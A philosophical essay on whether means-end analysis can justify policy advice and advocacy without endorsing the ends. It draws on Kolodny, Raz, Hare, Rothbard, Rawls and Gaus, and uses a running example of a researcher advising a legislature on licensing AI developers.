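Most people agree that it is a fault to keep an end, believe that only one means will achieve it, and refuse that means. Kolodny doubts that this is a separate kind of fault. He asks what reason anyone has to be coherent as such. The poisoner could become coherent by reaching for the third spoonful, and it is hard to see what would be good about that. A reason for coherence would also have to apply to beliefs and intentions together, but beliefs are supported by evidence and intentions by the value of the action.

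In Kolodny's view, the incoherent person has made a more specific mistake than incoherence. If her end isn't worth having, she should drop it. If it is, the reasons for the end are also reasons for the means, and she should take the means. When we call her irrational, we are pointing out what she already believes she has reason to do.

An objection to Kolodny's account appears in the encyclopedia entry he wrote with Brunero. A woman knows that she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss. Instead she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry out the plan. Her decision goes against her own view of her reasons, yet it seems to make her more coherent in some way that Kolodny's account doesn't explain.

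Optional ends are also difficult for him. Suppose the legislature could reasonably have aimed to avert either five accidents or six, and it chose six. If it now refuses licensing, the means to that end, it seems to be at fault. But there may be no single attitude that it ought to change, since it could either lower the target or adopt licensing.

Despite these problems, Kolodny's view suggests that the researcher should ask how much the legislature's vote adds to her case. If accidents kill people and licensing would prevent them at a tolerable cost, that is already a reason to adopt licensing. If the target were worthless, voting for it would not make licensing a good idea. The vote may carry authority of its own, and it may decide between equally reasonable targets, but neither point follows merely from the legislators wanting something. On this view, she would do better to defend the target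 than to point out that the legislators hold it.

### "If you want to, you have to"

A more cautious defender may reply that the "ought" in step 3 was meant in a weaker sense. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave the example "If the house is to be made habitable, it ought to be heated." This seems to mean only that the house will not be habitable unless someone heats it. Linguists call such sentences anankastic conditionals, from the Greek word for necessity. *Anankastic Conditionals and Related Matters* (von Fintel and Iatridou 2006) credits another example to Kjell Johan Sæbø: "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train." Someone can accept this claim about the New York subway and still believe that you ought to stay at home.

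Von Fintel and Iatridou also use a pair of sentences from the philosopher R. M. Hare:

- If you want sugar in your soup, you should ask the waiter.
- If you want sugar in your soup, you should see a doctor.

You can advise someone who wants sugar on how to get it, or you can treat the wish as a symptom. "If you want to kill all redheads, you should set up a register" is advice of the first kind, and "If you want to kill all redheads, you should see a doctor" is advice of the second. Someone could accept both without contradiction, but only the second involves a judgement of the end.

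Dunaway and Silk observe in *Whither Anankastics?* that it can be natural to accept a sentence like the first, accept that the person does want sugar, and still resist the conclusion that he ought to ask the waiter. With an ordinary conditional, this would be a mistake. One explanation, which *A pragmatic solution to anankastic conditionals* (2025) attributes to von Fintel and Iatridou, is that the sentence contains an unspoken purpose clause. For example, "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train" is short for "If you want to go to Harlem, then to go to Harlem you have to take the A train." Someone who wants to go can conclude only that to get to Harlem, they have to take the A train. Other linguists look for the explanation in the meaning of "want".

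With the purpose clause, step 3 means that to avert six accidents, the legislature has to adopt licensing. This is true and value-free, but it only repeats step 1. It doesn't depend on step 2, since it would be just as true if nobody minded accidents. The verb also matters, because "have to" implies that there is no other way, while "ought to", in sentences of this kind, often implies only that one way is the best. Without the target of six, the researcher could claim at most that licensing is best, and for that she would again need the legislators' weights.

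The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that hypothetical imperatives do more than report a relation between means and ends. The blog post *Hypothetical Imperatives* (2010) discusses this point using the example of someone who wants to torture children and could do so by volunteering as a babysitter. We can grant that he "should" volunteer, given what he wants, and add that he shouldn't want it. The post suggests that the extra element in the imperative may be a wide-scope requirement, which he could meet either by volunteering or by giving up his end. Such a requirement would add something to the fact that volunteering serves his end, but it would not favour volunteering over giving up the end.

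### What is left of step 3

The table assumes that the facts about means are correct and that the people concerned really hold the end.

| View | What follows for the legislature | What follows for the majority who hate redheads |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope, with a full "ought" | It ought to adopt licensing | They ought to set up the register |
| Wide scope | It ought to adopt licensing, give up its target or revise its belief about the means | They can do as they ought by giving up their end |
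| Williams | Its members have a reason to adopt licensing, if sound deliberation from their motives leads there | They may have a reason to set up the register, and may have none to stop |
| Mark Schroeder | It has some reason to adopt licensing | They have some reason, but far stronger ones against |
| Kolodny | It has reason to adopt licensing if it has reason to avert the accidents | Their wish gives them no reason |
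| Necessary condition | Without licensing it will miss its target | Without the register they will miss some redheads |

Step 3 is the claim in the first row, and the register is reason enough to reject it. Of the other claims, the wide-scope result is probably the most useful to the researcher, because she can defend it without deciding whether desires give reasons. She can write, "If you keep your target and trust my forecasts, you cannot consistently reject licensing."

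If she writes "You ought to adopt licensing" and means it unconditionally, she needs the further premise that preventing six accidents is worth what licensing costs. Many legislators would accept this premise, and she could state it and argue for it. Her case would then be stronger, but it would no longer rest on instrumental analysis alone.

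## Whether recommending a means commits the adviser to the end

The researcher might say that the legislature supplies the missing premise, that averting six accidents is worth what licensing costs, and that she only works out what follows from it. Step 4 of the five-step argument is the general form of this claim, that one can recommend a means M without valuing the end E.

In *Implicit Moralizing*, a section of *Power and Market*, Rothbard accepts that an economist can explain the consequences of an action as a mere technician. But he argues that an economist who advises a client on the best way to reach an end commits himself to that end, so one who tells a government how to influence the money market quickly commits himself to the view that governments should manipulate that market.

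Rothbard's essay in Dolan's collection adds three cases. A physician who advises a patient commits himself to the ethic of good health. An economist who tells a steel company how to increase its profits shares the owner's judgement that higher profits are desirable. In the third case, the Nazis hire an economist to find the most efficient way of setting up concentration camps. Rothbard says that by agreeing to make the camps more efficient, the economist agrees to make them "better", and so commits himself to the camps as a desirable goal. For Rothbard, it would make no difference if most Germans supported the camps.

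This argument depends on an ambiguity in "better". To say that a more efficient camp is better at imprisoning people is only an instrumental judgement in Hempel's sense. It doesn't follow that the world is better for having the camp in it, and the economist who did the calculations may not believe that it is.

Rothbard mentions an economist who hates the camps and sabotages them by giving bad advice. He concludes that an adviser always takes a side, for or against the client. This is weaker than his claim in *Power and Market* that advisers are always on the client's side, but it still leaves out the economist who gives a steel company accurate advice and doesn't care about its profits. Rothbard could reply that she takes the company's side by helping it. That is true in the sense that her advice raises its profits, but Rothbard's thesis was about what she values.

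### Speaking from someone else's point of view

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a familiar way of telling people what they ought to do without accepting the standard behind the "ought". McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, quotes his best-known example. An Orthodox Jew who knows little about rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in it, "What should I do?" The friend tells him, but both men know that the answer isn't the friend's own view of what the man really ought to do. In another example, Raz goes to a dinner party with a vegetarian and warns him, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz eats meat, so he doesn't think the meat is a reason to avoid the dish.

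Raz called such statements detached. A fellow vegetarian could give the same warning in the same words, but it would be a committed statement.

Professionals often make detached statements. Carpentier explains in *Legal Statements* that a lawyer who advises a client adopts the point of view of someone who accepts the law, but need not share it. The lawyer may think a tax rule absurd and still tell the client that she ought to file by Friday. The client can act directly on this advice, whereas a sociologist's remark that most people file on time would be much less useful to her.

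Philosophers disagree about what detached statements mean. Raz denied that they are implicit conditionals of the form "if the rule is valid, you ought". On his view, the speaker says "you ought" on the assumption that the rule is valid. Carpentier notes that this view has puzzled many legal theorists, because it makes detached statements partly descriptive and partly normative.

When a Catholic advises an Orthodox Jewish friend on what rabbinical law requires, McBride analyses the advice as a wide-scope requirement. In effect, the friend ought either to do what the law requires or to stop intending to follow Orthodox Judaism. McBride adds that other norms can override such a requirement. A psychopath who can't give up his intention to be a serial killer ought to keep it and not act on it, because the norm against murder takes priority.

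Step 4 doesn't depend on which account is right, because on both a speaker can give advice without accepting the listener's standard. The researcher can therefore say "You should adopt licensing" to legislators who have told her their target, and mean it as the Catholic expert meant his advice. But this works only because the legislators know how she means it. If a newspaper prints the same sentence, its readers will probably take it as her own opinion.

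### What it takes to drop the "if"

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that moral judgements prescribe actions, much as commands do. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he argued that nobody can validly infer a command from facts alone, except for hypothetical imperatives, because they contain only what is already implicit in the facts. One of his examples, which the philosophy blog The Grice Club (2011) discusses, is the instruction to go to a particular shop if you want to go to the largest grocer in Oxford. Hare took this to be equivalent to saying that the shop is the largest grocer in Oxford.

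The blog's objection is that "If you want to go to the town hall, go to the town square" can be good advice even though the square is not the town hall. This is a fair criticism of the equivalence, but the advice still conveys only the fact that people can reach the hall by going to the square. Similarly, in an example from the profile *Richard M Hare*, a person who says "If you want to rob the bank, you ought to plan your getaway carefully" is not recommending robbery.

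Dropping the "if" from advice changes whether the adviser is committed to the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains Hare's view with the advice "If you want to get drunk every evening, you should work in a bar." Hare thought that "you want to" stands in for a command, which English grammar doesn't allow after "if". The reasoning starts from a command to get drunk every evening, adds the fact that only a job in a bar would make this possible, and ends with a command to take such a job.

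Someone has to issue the first command to reach the second, and it isn't enough for the listener to want to get drunk. Hare compared the conditional to what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called an inference ticket. It entitles anyone who issues the first command to issue the second, but an adviser can state the conditional without issuing either command.

If Hare is right, the researcher prescribes nothing when she says "If you want to avert at least six accidents, adopt licensing." But if she says "Adopt licensing" on her own account, and her only ground is that licensing would avert six accidents, she is also prescribing that end. She may also be prescribing consequences she foresees but doesn't intend. The encyclopedia suggests that Hare could accept that if you tell someone to get drunk, knowing it will give him a hangover, you are telling him to have a hangover, even if you don't intend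 it. In the same way, the researcher would be telling the country to spend 6 billion dollars.

Rothbard is therefore right about an adviser who gives an unconditional command in her own voice and has no other ground for it, but wrong about one who makes her advice conditional on the client's wanting the end, or whose client understands that condition without her stating it.

### Presupposing a goal without promoting it

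Carrier applies this distinction to scientific advisers, who he thinks may presuppose a social goal but should not promote it. They can do this by stating the goal as a separate premise. In 2006 and 2007 the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about whether spending heavily at once to slow climate change would be worth the cost. Much depended on the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. Nordhaus used 6 per cent a year and Stern 1.4 per cent. A loss of 1,000 dollars a century from now counts as about 3 dollars today at Nordhaus's rate and about 249 dollars at Stern's.

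Nordhaus had based his discount rate on market interest rates, which made it look like a fact. Carrier agrees with Stern that choosing a rate is an ethical decision about how to share a burden between generations. Nordhaus later adjusted his model to let users try different rates. An adviser who says "If you discount the future at 1.4 per cent, you should act now" presupposes Stern's judgement without promoting it.

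Advisers can also accept a goal as a commission. Politicians choose the goal and appoint scientists to find ways of reaching it, and the scientists work as if the goal were their own. Carrier remarks that climate scientists did not themselves choose between studying how to preserve humanity and how to "kick it over the cliff". But commissioned advisers may be less independent, because their work follows what politicians or the public already want.

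Carrier therefore recommends that advisers also prepare several policy packages, each with a different goal. In an epidemic, one package might put public health first, another the economy and another individual liberty. Advisers should make each package coherent and feasible, and state its side effects openly. He hopes that opposing groups will trust the advisers more if each group finds its own concerns reflected in one of the packages. Advisers should also resist politicians who press them for a single answer.

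This is a good answer to Rothbard for the researcher's report, but somebody has to decide which packages to write. A committee could work out how to use an epidemic to cut pension spending by letting old people die, and its analysis might be accurate. No decent committee would offer this option. Its members would be right to leave it out, but they would be judging that some goals don't deserve their help.

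### What an adviser has to accept

Rothbard's word "commit" covers several different claims that an adviser might have to accept in order to defend giving advice:

- Goodness: the end is good.
- Authority: the client is entitled to choose the end.
- Permission: it is permissible to help the client reach it.
- Selection: this advice is worth giving, rather than other advice that is equally true.

The table applies these to Rothbard's cases.

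| Adviser | Goodness | Authority | Permission | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | She may doubt that this patient's health is a good thing | Patients may look after their own health | Usually yes | The patient asked |
| Steel company's economist | He may not care about its profits | Owners may seek profit within the law | Usually yes | The company pays for this advice |
| Adviser on the money market | She may oppose the policy | A lawful government may usually set it | Usually yes | The government asked |
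| Adviser on concentration camps | He may think the camps evil | Nobody is entitled to choose this end | No | Nothing could make this advice worth giving |

Suppose the physician's patient is a retired torturer. The physician may think the world would be better without him and still tell him to take his tablets. She can defend this advice without claiming that his recovery is good. She can say that even a torturer is entitled to look after his health, and that doctors may help anyone do so.

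An adviser can sometimes also recommend a means without believing that the client has the authority to pursue the end. A socialist economist may believe that private owners have no right to run the steel industry, and see no good in their profits, but still advise a steel company to close an inefficient furnace. She must think it permissible to help, though, perhaps because the advice will do no harm or may save jobs at the other furnaces.

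The camp adviser has neither defense, because the Nazis were not entitled to imprison and murder people, and helping them was not harmless. His work could seem defensible to him only if he believed that the camps were good. Rothbard's example is probably so persuasive because we assume that anyone who helped willingly must have believed this. But an economist who thinks the camps are evil, and helps for the salary, doesn't start to think them good when he signs the contract. He is no better than a colleague who believes in them, and he may be worse, since he knows that what he is doing is wrong. The case shows that giving advice can be wicked, but it doesn't show that advisers must value their clients' ends.

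Rothbard's objection therefore does not refute step 4. Like the physician and the economists, our researcher can recommend a means without valuing the end. A detached recommendation can be value-free in what it asserts, but the adviser's decision to give it depends on her view that it is permissible to help. That view is a value judgement, and no study of means and ends can establish it.

### Helping with a wrong

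An adviser sometimes has to judge the end before deciding whether she may help. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that people can be complicit in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, if they contribute to it and know, or should know, that they are doing so. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they acted, and how much they contributed. They deserve more if they also share the wrongdoer's purpose.

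On this view, the camp economist can't excuse himself by saying he only answered a technical question. He might also say that another economist would have given the same advice. That may reduce the difference he made, but if ten economists are willing to help, each can make this excuse, and the camps will still run on one economist's advice. A harder case is an economist who stays in his post to improve the food supply. Fewer prisoners starve because of him, but the camp also runs more smoothly. To decide whether to stay, he has to weigh the lives he saves against the help he gives the camp.

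All these judgements depend on how bad the client's end is. An adviser who refused on principle to judge her clients' ends could not distinguish the steel company from the camp. She can therefore be neutral in the way Weber and Schurz recommend only after she has decided which clients she may serve. This is easy to overlook when the ends are harmless, such as fewer accidents and cheap services. But if the researcher learned that the legislature's real aim was to exclude an unpopular minority, she would have to consider whether to withdraw.

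She also has to consider what the client will do with good advice. The encyclopedia entry on Hare discusses the instruction "Light the fuse and step back three paces." It seems to imply "Light the fuse", but you might hesitate to tell someone to light a fuse if you knew he would forget to step back. Suppose the researcher recommends a licensing agency with a right of appeal, and knows the legislature will create the agency and drop the appeals. She can't call her advice harmless on the grounds that the agency she described was fairer.

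### Choosing among true statements

Even an adviser who is allowed to help has to choose which recommendations to make. If the legislature drops its target, the researcher's forecasts support three conditional recommendations, one for each regime, and which one applies depends on how much people would pay to avert an accident. She can put all three in a report. When she campaigns for licensing, she repeats only the one that applies if people would pay the most, though her analysis supports the other two just as well.

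There are many more recommendations that she could make. She could tell lawyers who want more work which regime would produce the most lawsuits. She could tell people who want AI companies to leave the country which tax would be most likely to drive them out. Both might be true and well supported. This suggests an argument against the idea that instrumental analysis alone can justify advocacy:

1. Countless statements of the form "if you want E, do M" are true.
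2. Instrumental analysis can show which of them are true, but not which of them to press on the public.
3. An advocate presses a few of them and leaves out the rest.
4. So if her advocacy is justified, part of the justification comes from outside the analysis.

Carrier makes a related point about science in general. Trivial truths are easy to find, so scientists look for significant ones and need standards of significance. He describes research on menopause between 1970 and 2000, which mostly treated a lack of oestrogen as an illness and neglected social factors. The emphasis changed with a rival approach based on the view that menopause is a normal transition, like puberty. Ideas about womanhood had influenced what researchers looked for and which findings seemed relevant.

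One reply to the selection argument is that a researcher can make the selection using the standards of inquiry, which the definition of "value-free" allows. A journal may publish her study because it explains something or makes a surprising prediction. But these standards don't explain why she should campaign. By her twentieth newspaper article, the finding is no longer new, and repeating it adds nothing to what economists know.

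She might instead tell her readers only how to get what they already want. This would rule out the advice about driving companies abroad if nobody wanted that. But her readers want both cheap services and few accidents, so she would still have to decide which of her three statements to emphasise. She would also be relying on the view that people should be told how to get what they want, a modest value judgement that her analysis doesn't supply.

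People often say true things for no particular reason, and a whim may explain why the researcher wrote a letter to the editor. But when a critic asks what entitles her to campaign for a rule that will bind everyone, she can't cite a whim as her justification.

The selection argument shows that the adviser needs some reason of her own, but not that she values reducing accidents. Her reason might have nothing to do with accidents.

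### Fees, democracy and duty

She might say that she campaigns because someone pays her. The fee can explain what she does, and if the work is harmless, it may be a good reason for her to accept it. But it gives her readers no reason to think the country should have this law, since she would have the same reason to campaign against licensing if the association of developers offered her more.

Most people think it acceptable for lawyers to argue for whoever pays them. But a court hears both sides and has a judge to decide between them, whereas a newspaper reader may see only the researcher's article.

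Raz's account also raises a doubt about the paid campaigner's sincerity. As Carpentier explains, Raz distinguished strong acceptance of a rule, which is moral commitment, from weak acceptance, which rests on a person's own preferences or interests. He thought people who accept a rule only weakly but speak as if they were committed to it are insincere, which is different from being detached. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed, at least about judges. He thought they could sincerely apply the law without morally accepting it, because they work within a settled practice of applying laws of a certain kind. This defence is plausible for judges, whose role is public, but it would help a paid campaigner only if readers knew about the payment and understood what she had agreed to do.

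Respect for democratic choice is a more attractive reason. An elected legislature set the target and asked for her help. She can think the target too strict and still believe the legislators were entitled to set it. Respecting their choice commits her to a judgement about democracy, but not to the end. It gives her a good reason to answer the legislature's questions honestly, and perhaps to tell the public that the legislature will miss its target without licensing.

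Respect for the legislature's choice gives the researcher much less reason to campaign. Opponents who urge the legislature to lower its target are using the same democratic process. If they succeed and the legislature rejects the bill, respect for its choice seems to require her to accept the result, or at least gives her no reason to fight it, so she must have another reason if she keeps collecting signatures.

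Professional duty can mean two different things. A press officer at a government department may have a duty to promote the licensing bill because that is her job. Her employer has chosen the message, and if the bill is bad, she has to ask herself whether to keep the job. A scientist may instead have a duty to warn people. Carrier cites scientists who warned about the pesticide DDT, the ozone layer and plastic in the oceans. He connects this duty with the philosopher Karl Popper's principle "sagesse oblige", which holds that people who can see further bear more responsibility.

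A duty to warn can justify speaking without being asked. A seismologist who expects an earthquake, for example, has a duty to tell the residents, but no duty to tell property speculators which houses will soon be cheap. Both groups would be hearing the truth, and it would help both get what they want. The duty covers only the residents because it is bad for people to die in earthquakes. So if our researcher says she has a duty to warn the country about AI accidents, she is relying on the value of preventing them and can no longer claim to be indifferent to the end.

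### Whether a campaigner can stay detached

Raz's Catholic is answering a friend's question. He knows which point of view to speak from, and his friend knows that he doesn't share it. A campaigner usually has none of these advantages, because nobody has asked for her opinion and her readers have many points of view.

She could make her position clear by adding a few sentences to each newspaper article: "The legislature wants to avert at least six accidents. It will miss that target without licensing. I take no view on the target." This is a detached statement, and she can defend it as long as her opponents dispute only her forecasts. But the developers' association will probably also say that averting six accidents isn't worth 6 billion dollars. If she replies that it is, she has started to defend the end. If she says the legislature should decide that, she stays detached but leaves her opponents'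 main objection unanswered.

Slogans and petitions make it even harder for an adviser to stay detached from the end. "Pass the licensing bill" states no condition, and people who sign a petition with those words are asking for the bill, not for consistency between the bill and a target.

A person can utter such a sentence on someone else's behalf. Carpentier recounts an example of Hart's in which a German officer orders English-speaking prisoners of war to stand up. The interpreter says "Stand up!" but doesn't give the order himself. The researcher might claim to be the legislature's interpreter in the same way. But an interpreter only passes on what someone else says, whereas the researcher chooses her own arguments and audiences and keeps campaigning when the legislature is silent. Her readers also listen to her largely because they think she is giving her own expert opinion. If they thought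 she was only interpreting, they could ask the legislators instead.

Carrier accepts that scientists who campaign for a value are no longer giving scientific advice. They raise questions themselves, whereas an adviser answers the questions of politicians or society. He thinks such campaigning can be praiseworthy if it is done openly and not presented as advice. According to Rothbard, Mises eventually took a similar position on laissez-faire. He conceded that he could advocate it only as a citizen who shared the majority's desire for peace and prosperity, not as an economist. Rothbard found this value system "curiously bloodless" but agreed that it freed Mises from contradiction.

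The researcher could do the same without changing her mind, since she has wanted fewer accidents all along. She would have to say so in her articles and explain why she thinks preventing them is worth $6 billion.

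## Arguing from ends the speaker does not share

If the researcher campaigns openly as a citizen who wants fewer accidents, readers who want the same thing may join her. Other readers won't care about that goal, but the law will bind them too if she wins. Step 5 of the five-step argument is that whatever licenses recommending a means also licenses advocating it as a rule for everyone, which doesn't account for these other readers.

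A travel agent's customer can ignore the agent's advice, but once the licensing bill passes, a programmer needs a permit even if he never wanted cheap AI services and thinks people exaggerate the danger of accidents. If he asks the researcher why he should accept this, she may reply that licensing is the best way to achieve the legislature's ends. That explains why the legislature passed the law, but it gives him a reason to accept the law only if he shares those ends or ought to defer to the legislature's decisions, and her analysis shows neither.

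### What we owe to people who disagree

Many political philosophers think we owe the programmer a better answer. They hold that laws must be justifiable to the people who have to obey them, a view known as public reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that defenders of this view assume people who reason normally, in reasonably good conditions, will still disagree deeply about how to live, and not merely because of prejudice or selfishness. Without this assumption, it would be hard to see why political principles need to be acceptable to others as well as correct.

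The most influential version comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) describes public justification as argument addressed to others, which starts "from premises we accept and think others could reasonably accept" and reaches conclusions they could also reasonably accept. On his account, if officials and citizens vote sincerely on such reasons, the result is legitimate and binds even those who disagree, though they may keep arguing against it. He applied the requirement only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. A licensing bill might fall outside these, although a law that lets officials stop people publishing software also raises questions about free expression.

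Public justification, in Rawls's sense, argues from "premises we accept," which is a problem for anyone who hopes to advocate a law without endorsing its ends. The researcher doesn't care what AI services cost, so she can't publicly justify a regime by arguing that it keeps them cheap.

One of Rawls's historical examples comes close to instrumental analysis. In 1784–85 Patrick Henry and James Madison argued over whether Virginia should establish the Anglican Church. Henry claimed that the state should provide for teachers of Christian knowledge because such knowledge improves people's morals and preserves the peace. As Rawls reads him, Henry recommended Christian knowledge as an effective way to achieve good and peaceable conduct, seemingly not as good in itself. Madison answered that orderly society did not need an established church, and could point to Pennsylvania, which had prospered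 without one.

An atheist could have followed this argument and checked much of it. But both men wanted a peaceful society, so neither argued from an end he did not share. Even if Henry had been right about the effects, a Virginian of another faith could have objected to a law that favoured a church he thought mistaken.

### The same reasons or different ones

Philosophers usually read Rawls as requiring consensus, in which citizens justify a law to one another by reasons they can all share. Gerald Gaus instead defended convergence, in which a law can be justified when each person has sufficient reason to accept it, even if everyone has a different reason.

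Suppose a bill requires developers to report serious accidents. Insurers support it because they need data to set premiums. Small developers support it because they want to learn from the mistakes of large ones. A religious congregation supports it because its members think that people who cause harm should confess. Each group can support the bill without accepting, or even understanding, the others' reasons.

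Convergence looks like the best hope for step 5. The researcher could show each group that the rule serves that group's ends without holding any of those ends herself. But the test is hard to pass, because a single group with good enough reasons to object can defeat the law. *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour* (Wong 2018) contrasts two positions on what the state owes unreasonable dissenters. Stephen Macedo and Jonathan Quong think the state owes them a justification, but it need not be one they will accept. Gaus and his co-author Kevin Vallier think a law is illegitimate if such people reject it for their own religious reasons.

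Licensing fails Gaus's test in the example of the three groups of voters. Groups B and C, together 60 per cent of the electorate, would rather have no new rule, and nothing suggests that they are confused about their own values. Liability fails too, because group C objects to the lawsuits. Unlike Buchanan's unanimity principle, the test doesn't protect whatever law is already in force. Gaus would compare even a long-established licensing law with having no such law, and would therefore reject it. His test favours people who want fewer laws, and critics can fairly ask why the absence of a law need not be justified to the people whom accidents would harm.

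The reporting bill passes the test, but it could take more than one form. Reports could go to the public within three days, or to a confidential office within thirty. If everyone prefers either version to having no rule, but people disagree about which is better, the test doesn't determine which to adopt. Gaus made a similar point about moral practices in general in Cato Unbound's *Talking Talking* (2011), writing that a plausible analysis "can only provide a set of eligible options". A researcher who campaigns for public reports needs some other justification for preferring them.

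She would also be relying on the principle that laws must be justifiable to everyone they bind. That is a moral principle about how to treat people, and a study of what different laws achieve cannot establish it. If she rejects the principle, she has to explain why she may help impose a rule on people when she can offer them no reason for it. So step 5 fails whether or not she accepts public reason. The permission to advise someone about that person's ends doesn't extend to binding other people, and any justification for binding them includes a value judgement.

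### Reasoning from conjecture

The researcher may still want to offer reasons based on the programmer's own views. Rawls called one way of doing this reasoning from conjecture. We argue from what we believe, or guess, are other people's basic doctrines, and try to show them that they can endorse a reasonable political conception, despite what they may have thought. For example, an atheist might suggest to believers that religious toleration expresses the limits God sets to human liberty. She offers this as something they could say consistently with their faith, without asserting it herself.

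Rawls added that conjecture must be sincere and not manipulative. He required speakers to explain their intentions openly, say that they do not assert the premises they argue from, and aim to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be partly their own.

A conjecture resembles a detached statement, but Raz's Catholic was only answering a friend's question. Someone who reasons from conjecture starts with a conclusion and looks for a way to reach it from another person's beliefs. This is why Rawls asks her to state her intentions as well as the fact that she does not share those beliefs.

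Rawls also denied that conjecture is a form of public reasoning. It can prepare people to accept shared political reasons, but it can't replace those reasons. He used it to win support for constitutional democracy, a much larger goal than passing a licensing bill. The researcher can borrow the method, but she can't claim that Rawls thought conjecture was enough to justify a particular law.

The legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman developed Rawls's brief remarks in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012), which defends the method against three objections: that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret other people's beliefs. According to the profile *Micah J. Schwartzman*, he argues that officials who give insincere reasons disrespect the people they govern and damage public debate, which leads to worse decisions.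 A defence of conjecture therefore has to show that a person can argue from beliefs she rejects without pretending to hold them.

Wong tries to show this in reply to Matthew Clayton and David Stevens, who argued in 2014 that politicians and philosophers should leave religious arguments to religious citizens. They thought that a politician who takes a side on a religious question alienates citizens on the other side. If she argues only conditionally, she seems disingenuous, because she has read the scriptures looking for liberal conclusions. Wong answers that having a prior view is normal in any debate, and that only hiding it is dishonest. A speaker can avoid the charge if she discloses what she believes and why she is speaking, and is open to changing her mind. He thinks a liberal should be ready to give up even her liberalism if her opponents' reasons are strong enough.

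His example is a speech that Senator Bernie Sanders gave in September 2015 to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, an evangelical university. Sanders, a secular Jew, quoted Matthew and Amos to argue that Christians should find great income inequality intolerable. He told the audience that he was not a theologian or an expert on the Bible, and he acknowledged that he and they disagreed about issues such as abortion. Some students praised his sincerity, and a few became supporters.

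A few students quoted in newspapers are not enough evidence to judge how well conjecture works. But the speech does show how much a speaker can disclose while still making the argument. It also shows that Sanders, though he did not share his listeners' religious premises, cared a great deal about inequality and had his own reasons for opposing it.

### Sincere speakers whom nobody believes

Stevens and Clayton, in *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, accept Wong's account of sincerity but reply that it misses their point. A sincere speaker may still seem disingenuous to the people she wants to persuade. They may suspect that her purpose has biased her reading of their religion, or find it arrogant for an outsider to tell lifelong believers what it means. Her disclosure can make matters worse, because someone who begins by saying that she has good evidence against their faith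 seems to have little respect for it. She may also lack credibility, especially among people who defer to a religious authority.

Stevens and Clayton report Schwartzman's replies to the last of these worries. An outsider can show that she has studied the tradition. If believers insist that nobody can understand their view without living by it, she can answer that a view outsiders cannot learn about is hardly a suitable basis for public power. Schwartzman also points out that insiders sometimes can't speak, for instance because their community would ostracise them, and that an outsider may then do better.

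Stevens and Clayton think that conjecture avoids the charge of cultural imperialism when done properly, because the speaker accepts the listeners' starting points for the sake of argument and doesn't attack them. They object instead on practical grounds, because they think persuasion usually works better when it comes from someone who shares the listeners' faith.

They are probably right, and their advice applies outside religion. If the researcher tells a libertarian programmer that his love of freedom really supports licensing, he may reasonably wonder how hard she looked for arguments on the other side. A libertarian who has come to support licensing would get a better hearing. But if the researcher recruits this libertarian, pays him and edits his article, the problem remains. Readers will trust him because they think he reached his view independently, so they need to know about her part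 in it.

### Agreement on AI policy without agreed reasons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, looked for common ground more systematically in policy for superintelligent AI, meaning systems that would far surpass people in almost every kind of thinking. They asked which considerations deserve more weight in this area than in ordinary policy, whatever weight a person usually gives them, rather than deriving the best policy from one moral outlook. They compared the result to a vector field, which is like a map with an arrow at every point showing which way to move. For instance, if superintelligence might produce enormous wealth, people could have reason to care more than usual about sharing gains widely, whether they usually care a little or a lot.

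The three legislators who would pay 0.3, 1 and 2 billion dollars to avert an accident illustrate what such advice achieves. They favour no new rule, liability and licensing respectively. If the researcher finds that accidents do 50% more damage than everyone had thought, and each legislator raises the figure by half, the amounts become 0.45, 1.5 and 3 billion. The first now prefers liability, the second prefers licensing, and the third supports licensing more strongly. All three move towards stricter rules, but they still disagree about which regime to adopt, so anyone who campaigns for licensing has to argue for more than the shift they share.

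Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, look for agreement on policies between two groups of AI policy researchers, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and the other with the possible dangers of much more advanced systems. They propose what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. This suits cases where the theoretical dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

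One of their examples is a restriction on AI tools that let governments or companies shape what people see and think. The first group may want it because of surveillance and manipulation today. The second may fear that one generation could use such technology to fix its own values permanently. Both can support the same law and sincerely give their own reasons for it, so these allies converge without anyone needing to reason from conjecture.

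Some historical evidence supports Stix and Maas. They describe how scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete goals, built links with policymakers and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. In the early 2000s, by contrast, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly and may have lost influence as a result. The two cases are three or four decades apart and involve very different technologies, so they don't prove much about AI.

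Stix and Maas acknowledge that the agreement may break down as AI changes, and that nobody can predict where because the parties never examined their differences. It may also end a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. If the parties agree only on a vague principle, such as "developers should ensure responsible AI development", they get what Stix and Maas call the worst of both worlds, because they have stopped debating the principle without gaining a policy.

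Arguing this way can also mislead the legislators who receive the proposal. Stix and Maas want policymakers to see a united expert community with a coherent agenda. But a legislator may take that unity as a sign that the experts agree about the danger, when they agree only about the bill. She would want to know this before relying on their support for the next bill.

### Choosing which standpoints to include

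Whether a policy has support "from many standpoints" depends on which standpoints the researcher lists and how she divides them. She might examine utilitarianism, human rights, national security, consumer protection and Catholic social teaching, and find that all five support licensing. If she added libertarianism, she would find one that opposes it. If she split human rights into the right to life and freedom of expression, she might find another.

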